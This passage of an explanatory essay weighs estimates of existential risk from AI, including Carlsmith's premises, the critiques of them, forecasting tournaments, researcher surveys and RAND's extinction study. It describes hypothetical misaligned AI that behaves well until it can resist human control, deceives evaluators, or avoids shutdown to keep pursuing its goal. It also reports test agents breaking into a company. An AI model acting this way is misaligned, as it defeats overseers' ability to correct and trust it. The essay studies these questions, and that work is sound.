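Carlsmith gave disempowerment only 40% because damage equal to six hurricanes is far less severe than the loss of all human power. After a disaster on that scale, governments might impose rules or bans that now seem out of the question. People have held back from technologies before. Accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power, and scientists have avoided cloning humans. But AI might improve too fast for anyone to react, or cautious developers might lose out to reckless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well for years, until it could resist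 human control without much risk.

Carlsmith assigned a 95% probability to the last premise, that humanity losing power permanently and unintentionally would be an existential catastrophe. The other 5% covers the possibility that the machines would create a good future anyway.

### What the numbers add up to

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. To see where the doubt lies, set one premise at a time to 100% and leave the others alone:

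| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable, planning systems are feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| It disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

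Developments since 2021 have affected the feasibility premise the most. Carlsmith thought then that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours. It is debatable whether any of these agents meets all three of his conditions, but the premise only requires that such systems become feasible by 2070, and in 2026 it would be odd to give that a probability much below 100%.

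Yet this raises the total only from about 5% to about 8%. If the incentives premise is also certain, which is reasonable given how much companies spend on building agents, the total is 9.9%. Someone astonished by AI progress since 2021 and someone who expected all of it could therefore still disagree about the risk as much as ever. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether alignment is so hard and whether a failure would spread to the whole world, two premises that together reduce the total by a factor of more than six.

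The 7.9% holds Carlsmith's other numbers fixed, so it isn't a proper update of his estimate. He counted the fifty years until 2070 as a reason for hope about alignment, and if capable systems arrive early in that period, researchers will have had less time to prepare. But they can now study real systems that he didn't have when he wrote. It is hard to say whether the shorter time or the access to real systems matters more.

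In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not explain which premises' probabilities he had changed. Even the original 5% was unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his best guess varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

### The trouble with multiplying

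A long chain of premises can make the final estimate too low. People don't like to say 99%, so every extra premise tends to reduce the total even if it is nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. People may also judge a later premise without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment would probably have turned out to be very hard, and the next premise would seem more likely than it does now. And catastrophe could come by a route that skips a premise, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith accepts all of these points, and calls his total a lower bound for power-seeking AI as a whole.

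The same method can also produce too high an answer. A vivid story makes each step seem natural. If each of the six probabilities were 1.2 times what it should be, the product would be about three times too large. The list may also omit some steps. Carlsmith worried that he was describing "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

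One remedy is to use fewer steps. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version and still got about 5%, but he was already used to the longer one, so this was a weak check. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to break a claim into parts has a drawback too, because it can hide how many separate things must happen.

Other people's estimates of the premises are better evidence. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the six premises to superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports that they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had to feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and difficult alignment (58%). They gave much lower probabilities than he had to the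 remaining premises, with 25% for the trillion dollars of damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

The superforecasters' numbers for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%. Part of this fivefold gap could be statistical, since the product of the six medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' overall estimates. But we would also expect a gap if long chains of premises bias people's estimates downwards. Even 1% is well below Carlsmith's figure. He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record on long-term questions was unproven.

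### LeCun on the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks worries about power-seeking AI confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people imagine machines will want to dominate because humans and other social animals do. Evolution gave us that drive because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but a machine could be very intelligent without having any interest in ruling anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar point, joking that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming ruthless conquerors.

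This objection works against anyone who argues that AI will seek power because humans do. Carlsmith replies that his argument doesn't require an inherited drive, because a system would seek power as a means to whatever else it wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

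Carlsmith also suspects that people are more interested in power than they seem. Most will never try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is huge and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it, and on the laws and scruples that restrain them. An AI system far more capable than its surroundings could easily get a lot of power.

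Carlsmith takes seriously a better version of LeCun's objection, which is that evolution often rewarded power-seeking, whereas AI developers can train against it. If that training works, the danger mostly disappears. This version moves the disagreement from human nature to how well training works, which is the subject of the alignment premise.

### What the theorems prove

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, agrees that power would help with many goals. But he argues that Carlsmith's conclusion requires the much stronger claim that AI systems will seek power to an extreme degree and won't much care what happens to humanity as a result. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even among people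 who would rob a bank, very few want to rule the world.

Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues studied a model agent that moves between a finite number of states. It gets a reward in each one, and later rewards count for less. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

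V\* is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it made the best possible choices. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has power if it could do well from *s* under many different goals.

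A small example shows the idea behind their proof. An agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders, and shutting down is the best choice only in the two where "off" gets the 3. If the room had 99 states, shutting down would be best in only 1 of every 100 orders. Turner and his colleagues proved more generally that when one action keeps more options open than another, it is the better choice under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other is. Since being off leaves no options, staying on is better under most rearrangements.

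Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he objects to what people infer from it. He argues that an agent with power in this sense is just well placed to achieve its goals, which might be harmless ones such as saving the whales. Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and his colleagues conjectured that their agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but offered little argument for it.

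He then uses the same mathematics to challenge the argument. He replaces the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland now offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most rearrangements favour going there. If this is a sound guide to real agents, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But we can predict little about an agent from the number of its options if a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another.

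His last objection seems the most damaging. The theorem counts possible reward functions as if each were equally relevant, but training does not select values at random. A person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, but we can't infer from this how likely the person is to commit one.

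So the theorems do not show that real AI systems will seek power, let alone enough of it to disempower everyone. Carlsmith can mostly accept this. He cites Turner's work as a formal version of a similar argument, but his own reasons concern faulty training, and he never put the probability of the alignment premise above 40%. Thorstad attacks those reasons too, but less convincingly. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand human values too well to make such mistakes.

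Carlsmith had anticipated this in 2021. He expected capable systems to understand what people want, since understanding this makes them more useful, and thought the hard part was getting them to pursue it. A system that planned to deceive people would have given Thorstad the same answer. It would be much better evidence to see how an agent behaves during a long task when it thinks it can reach its goal by breaking a rule.

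### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the later premises. Narayanan was among the critics who denied in 2023 that extinction from AI was a global priority. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world under human direction. They object to treating AI as a separate species, and they use "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat it.

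Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns speed. They distinguish inventing a method from using it in products, and both from the spread of those products through society. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, a code editor with AI in it is a product, and people making simple apps with it are early adopters. A model can improve in months, while hospitals and power companies take years to change how they work. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also expect people to keep control through familiar means such as auditing and monitoring, and much human work to become this kind of supervision.

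If they are right, the damage and disempowerment premises are weakened most, because people would see small failures long before anyone gave AI systems control of anything vital, and would have time to respond. With feasibility treated as certain, Carlsmith's figures give a total probability of 7.9%. Replacing his figures for damage and disempowerment with the superforecasters' 25% and 5% lowers the total to about 0.4%.

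*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems fair, since a slow start could lead to many different outcomes. A bigger difficulty is that slow adoption, such as hospitals' caution about new software, protects only against systems that must be adopted before they can do harm. A misaligned system inside an AI company can do harm before it has any customers. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were still being tested.

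### Disempowerment and extinction

Carlsmith's argument concludes in existential catastrophe, not extinction, and all six of his premises could be true even if AI took over without killing anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well short of even an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' 40% on that point suggests that they did not expect disempowerment to kill everyone.

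The argument needs another step to show that humanity would go extinct, and Carlsmith supplies only part of it. He explains why AI systems in control might kill some people. Even without hating anyone, they might kill those who threatened their plans or competed for the same resources. Machines might also survive conditions that humans cannot, and biological weapons would not harm them. But these are reasons to defeat people who resist, and they are not enough to explain why a system that had already won would kill everyone else.

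Carlsmith's calculation doesn't include a probability that disempowerment would lead to extinction. With feasibility set to 100%, his figures imply an 8.3% chance of disempowerment by 2070. The chance of extinction would then be about 4% if disempowerment led to extinction half the time, or about 1 in 1,200 if it did so one time in a hundred.

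## Forecasts that rank AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

Carlsmith estimated only the risk from AI. Comparing it with nuclear war and pandemics requires estimates of all three on the same scale. The best-known are by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also worked on the limit for natural extinction risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated how likely each danger was to cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gave misaligned AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war 1 in 1,000 and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. His total for all risks was 1 in 6. By his estimates, misaligned AI is three times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as likely as nuclear war.

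### How Ord reached his figures

Ord could draw on the long survival of *Homo sapiens* to estimate the risk from natural disease, and on climate research to estimate the risk from nuclear war. He thought New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably get through a nuclear winter with most of their technology and institutions intact. He had to rely much more on judgement for engineered pandemics and AI.

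Ord explained his AI figure in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. The 50% has some outside support, because AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. The 20% is Ord's own judgement about a situation that has never arisen. Someone who accepted the 50% would have to cut the 20% to 0.2% to match his figure for nuclear war.

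Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as orders of magnitude, and said any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could easily close the gap between AI (1 in 10) and engineered disease (1 in 30), but not the gap between AI and nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the further worry that readers will anchor on his figures, starting from them and adjusting too little.

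His list also includes catastrophes short of extinction. An AI takeover in which nobody died would count towards the 1 in 10. A nuclear war that left survivors could count too, but only if they never recovered. The wider definition therefore probably raises AI's position on the list more than nuclear war's. But his AI figure covers only misaligned systems, so a virus that a terrorist designed using AI would presumably count as an engineered pandemic.

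### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October and ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters. The other eighty were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear war, disease or climate change, though some studied existential risk in general.

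The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They counted humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000, a looser definition than the death of every human being. Oman thought groups of a few thousand survivors could keep the species going, but under this definition humanity could count as extinct with that many people left.

Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because most of the forecasters will be dead by then, and nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. The Institute therefore gave bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say. It also asked dozens of short-term questions that it could check within a few years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in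 mixed teams.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and readers in the discussion below it compare the estimates for separate causes. These are the medians for events by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
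| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their estimates for natural and engineered disease add up to a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, slightly below their estimate for AI. The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes. They thought nuclear war was more likely than engineered disease to cause a catastrophe, but less likely to cause extinction.

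The order changes because the implied share of catastrophes that would end in extinction differs by cause. Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure for the same cause gives the superforecasters' shares as about 1 in 6 for AI, 1 in 54 for nuclear war and 1 in 80 for engineered disease. The experts' shares are 1 in 4 for AI, 1 in 15 for nuclear war and 1 in 3 for engineered disease. These figures are rough because dividing one group median by another doesn't necessarily give any participant's actual view. But they show that AI's high rank for extinction depends heavily on the belief that an AI disaster, once it had killed hundreds of millions of people, would be unusually likely to kill everyone.

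That belief is plausible if the AI seeks power and plans around people's defences, as Carlsmith imagined, but less so if, say, automated systems cause a series of power cuts and famines. The tournament's medians don't show how much weight participants gave to each kind of disaster.

The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war may be too high. If the yearly chance of war is 1%, their 0.074% implies that a war has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, which is at least ten times Oman's figure. They also thought nuclear war was more than seven times as likely as engineered disease to cause extinction, while Ord thought engineered disease was about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to do so. Ord and the superforecasters had heard most of the same arguments, yet they disagreed by a factor of more than 200 about how these two risks compare.

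### Who the experts were

The expert columns are also harder to compare across rows, because the AI figures come from AI specialists and the nuclear figures from nuclear specialists. People who choose to specialise in a danger probably tend to think it serious. The superforecasters all judged every danger, so their column is a better guide to ranking.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields either. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI, versus 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that academics who agree to spend months debating human extinction may be unusually open to strange ideas, which is a reasonable guess, though the tournament has no data on it.

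Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from how people judge remote possibilities in general. If so, how each person ranked the dangers is more informative than the size of their estimates, which varied widely. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%.

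A separate survey of the public gives another reason to distrust the size of the forecasts. When the Institute asked for odds as "1 in X" instead of percentages, and gave examples of very unlikely events, people's estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view, but nobody had tested this at the time. Even a thousandfold drop would be larger than the gap between the superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear war, though it might lower both figures together.

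### Arguing without agreeing

The tournament's organisers hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups closer, but it barely did, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

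Some participants blamed the format, which required them to argue in written comments. They often waited days for a reply and had forgotten the details by the time it came. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. Several thought smaller teams or phone calls would have worked better.

So the Institute tried again in 2023, with 22 people and a narrower question, and published the results in March 2024. Eleven were AI experts who were concerned about the risk, and the other eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered, was about 20%, and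 the sceptics' was 0.12%.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator would show that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that settling this question would close the twenty-point gap by about one percentage point, averaged over both possible answers. That is disappointing for anyone who hopes the next few years of experiments will end the argument, though a striking demonstration might persuade sceptics more than they expected.

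The two groups agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which could mean extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics mostly expected change to come slowly enough for people to adapt, at least during this century.

### What the forecasters missed

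By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

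They also underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests, which covered mathematics problems, general knowledge and reading long passages. Across those tests and the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

The evidence doesn't show that the superforecasters were also wrong about extinction. In 2022 they already gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) existed. If they thought extinction required such systems, treating the systems as certain raises their estimate of extinction risk from 0.38% to about 0.5%. As with Carlsmith's premises, most of their doubt was about what capable machines would do to humanity. Faster progress might increase the danger by leaving less time for precautions, but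 the test scores do not measure this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who did badly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends. This is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on those.

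### A newer ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, using two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

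In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. So assuming very capable AI arrives within a few years, these experts rank it above nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes combined, even for disasters well short of extinction. In 2022, the superforecasters had ranked nuclear war first for such disasters. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference is weak evidence that opinions changed, but it is consistent with the progress in AI between the surveys.

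Some experts on the panel also thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, which complicates any ranking. If a faulty AI warning system led a president to launch missiles, the deaths would come from nuclear war, but the cause would arguably be AI. Forecasters who count those deaths under nuclear war will rank the risks differently from those who count them under AI. As AI spreads, more disasters once classed as nuclear or biological could be counted as AI disasters, even if the world became no more dangerous.

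### Asking AI researchers

Journalists have reported figures from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, more widely than the tournament's. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the group surveyed researchers who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. Its best-known question is how likely it is that advances in AI will one day cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

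That question covers either of two outcomes, so someone who thinks AI will take power but keep everyone alive should give it a high probability. It also has no deadline, unlike Ord's figures and the tournament's. The survey did not include comparable questions about nuclear war or pandemics, so its results cannot be used to rank the three risks.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median answer in the 2023 survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out the second half of the question.

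The newest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Three versions of the question drew 1,489 answers in total. Just over half of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

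The mean is higher than the median because a few people give very large numbers. If five researchers answer 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 54%, the median is 10% but the mean is 18.2%. The real answers were spread out similarly. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the respondents said 1% or less, and argues that outsiders cannot defer to experts who disagree so widely. He is right that there is no consensus on a number, but there is rather more agreement that the number isn't negligible. Even so, a researcher who says 1% may only mean "very unlikely".

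Small changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely human inability to control AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than that of the outcome in general. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the 5% median for the general question. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not in any individual's. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

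The 2024 survey contains a still larger inconsistency. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

### Who answered

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. The low response rate could have biased the results, since worried researchers might have been keener to reply, or busy ones less so. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that it assigned questions to respondents at random and few people skipped them, so it is unlikely that only the worried answered the question about extinction. But worried researchers could still have been more likely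 to open the survey.

Slightly more than half of 1,489 respondents, or about 760 published AI researchers, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If nobody else invited to take the survey agreed with them, their share would be under 4%. The true share is probably much higher, but even 760 researchers are enough to refute the claim that only a handful of eccentrics take the risk seriously.

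The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because it draws its list of researchers from conferences where those companies now publish less. Some of these researchers are openly more worried. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

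Surveys of self-selected groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% from the audience of a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk, who were asked nearly the same question as the researchers before the event began. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is consistent with a median of 10%, since people can believe in a serious long-term danger and still worry more about deepfakes.

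How the outcome is defined matters as much as who is asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Such an outcome could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on losses alone. The tournament's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, is hundreds of times larger than a million deaths, and extinction is thousands of times larger, so these probabilities are not directly comparable with forecasts of either.

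Another reason not to count each new 10% as fresh support is that the estimates are probably not independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which includes the published surveys. Similarly, some of the human researchers who said 10% in 2024 had very likely seen Ord's figure or an earlier survey.

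### The objection that the numbers have no basis

Experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten thousand, which may be reason not to use them at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that any warning about an unprecedented disaster has to be somewhat speculative, but they object to turning the speculation into a percentage, which makes it look like a measurement, and then asking governments to act on it.

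They look for three things that might justify such a percentage, starting with induction from past cases. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of millions of similar drivers. AI has never caused extinction, and it isn't clear which past events are similar enough to count. People who compare AI with earlier inventions will expect humanity to survive, while people who compare it with the arrival of a more capable species will be much less confident. They can't use data to decide which comparison is right.

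A well-tested theory could also justify a numerical forecast. Astronomers can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid without any past cases, because they can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and work out the energy of an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that purely physical systems can be predicted in this way. The future of AI depends on what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves will do, and we have no comparable theory of how they will behave.

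This leaves subjective judgement. We often trust a forecaster's judgement without understanding it, for instance because she is well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. But the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within two years, and forecasts of rare events are the hardest to check.

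Errors in forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose real probability is 0.1%, most of them won't happen either way. Even if 1% were correct, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 such events occurred, so after 300 questions we could only begin to suspect that her forecasts were too high. The tournament had 38 resolved questions on all subjects. The usual scoring rules would also penalize her very little. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). On average, overstating a 0.1% risk as 1% worsens her score by less than a hundredth as much as saying a fair coin is 60% likely to land heads.

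The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats 0.38% or 10% as a measurement. Some experts would agree. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

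In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the site was then called, Aryeh Englander pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also said restrictions on AI were likely to increase existential risk. He asked how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. This is a good objection, because refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a belief about how dangerous it is.

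Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, defends the numbers on more modest grounds. Policymakers who know what experts and accurate forecasters think can say whether they are more or less worried than those groups, and explain why. Used this way, the numbers record opinion, so it matters less that they are uncalibrated. Without numbers, one person could use "unlikely" to mean 20% and another to mean 0.01%, and they might never notice that they disagree.

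Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two. P(doom) is slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Lohn agrees that little empirical evidence supports such estimates, but says experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available. He recommends that analysts also use methods that express uncertainty without a probability, because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. For example, someone who has no idea whether a coin is fair and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may both put the chance of heads at 50%.

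### The same test for nuclear war and pandemics

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI, but hardly any estimate of extinction risk from pandemics or nuclear war would pass their test either. No recorded epidemic has killed everyone, and titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that, in general, data about small disasters is mostly unreliable for predicting enormous ones. He adds that extrapolating from small disasters would work even worse for AI. Too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear most.

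Theory supports estimates of extinction risk better for nuclear war than for AI, because physics can predict part of the chain from explosion to famine. But no theory predicts whether leaders would launch the missiles or whether the last survivors would die out. Calibration doesn't help, because the superforecasters who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war have no track record on either.

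Our species' long survival puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural pandemics, and unlike the other estimates, this limit depends little on anyone's opinion. No such limit exists for engineered disease, which is as unprecedented as dangerous AI and depends just as much on what people choose to do. Nuclear war falls in between, because the decades without a nuclear attack put a loose limit on the yearly chance of war but give no evidence about whether anyone would survive one.

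The objection is a fair reason to reject Ord's claim that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, but it doesn't show that AI is the smaller danger. That would require a trustworthy estimate of the probability of extinction from nuclear war, and nobody has one. Anyone who would drop AI from the 2023 statement because its probability has no sound basis would have to drop engineered pandemics for the same reason.

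## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

Forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction without describing how it would happen. In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, two critics asked for such a description. One was Nello Cristianini, the AI professor quoted in Freethink. The other was Andrew Ng, who wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he expected AI to cause several harms, including bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, but couldn't see how it would lead to extinction.

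The demand for a specific pathway is reasonable, because other people can check a pathway one step at a time and look for places to block it. It has also proved hard to meet. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, admitted that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

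In May 2025 three sceptical researchers at the RAND Corporation, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the most detailed attempts to assess whether AI could kill everyone. RAND is an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

### A hypothesis that one good scenario could disprove

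Vermeer writes in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than "AI doom". His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They worked out how an AI might use each of three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) to kill every human. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors didn't count. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's academic review *Extinction of the human species* sets a similar standard, requiring a catastrophe to kill virtually everyone, reach every environment where people live, and defeat their efforts to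 respond.

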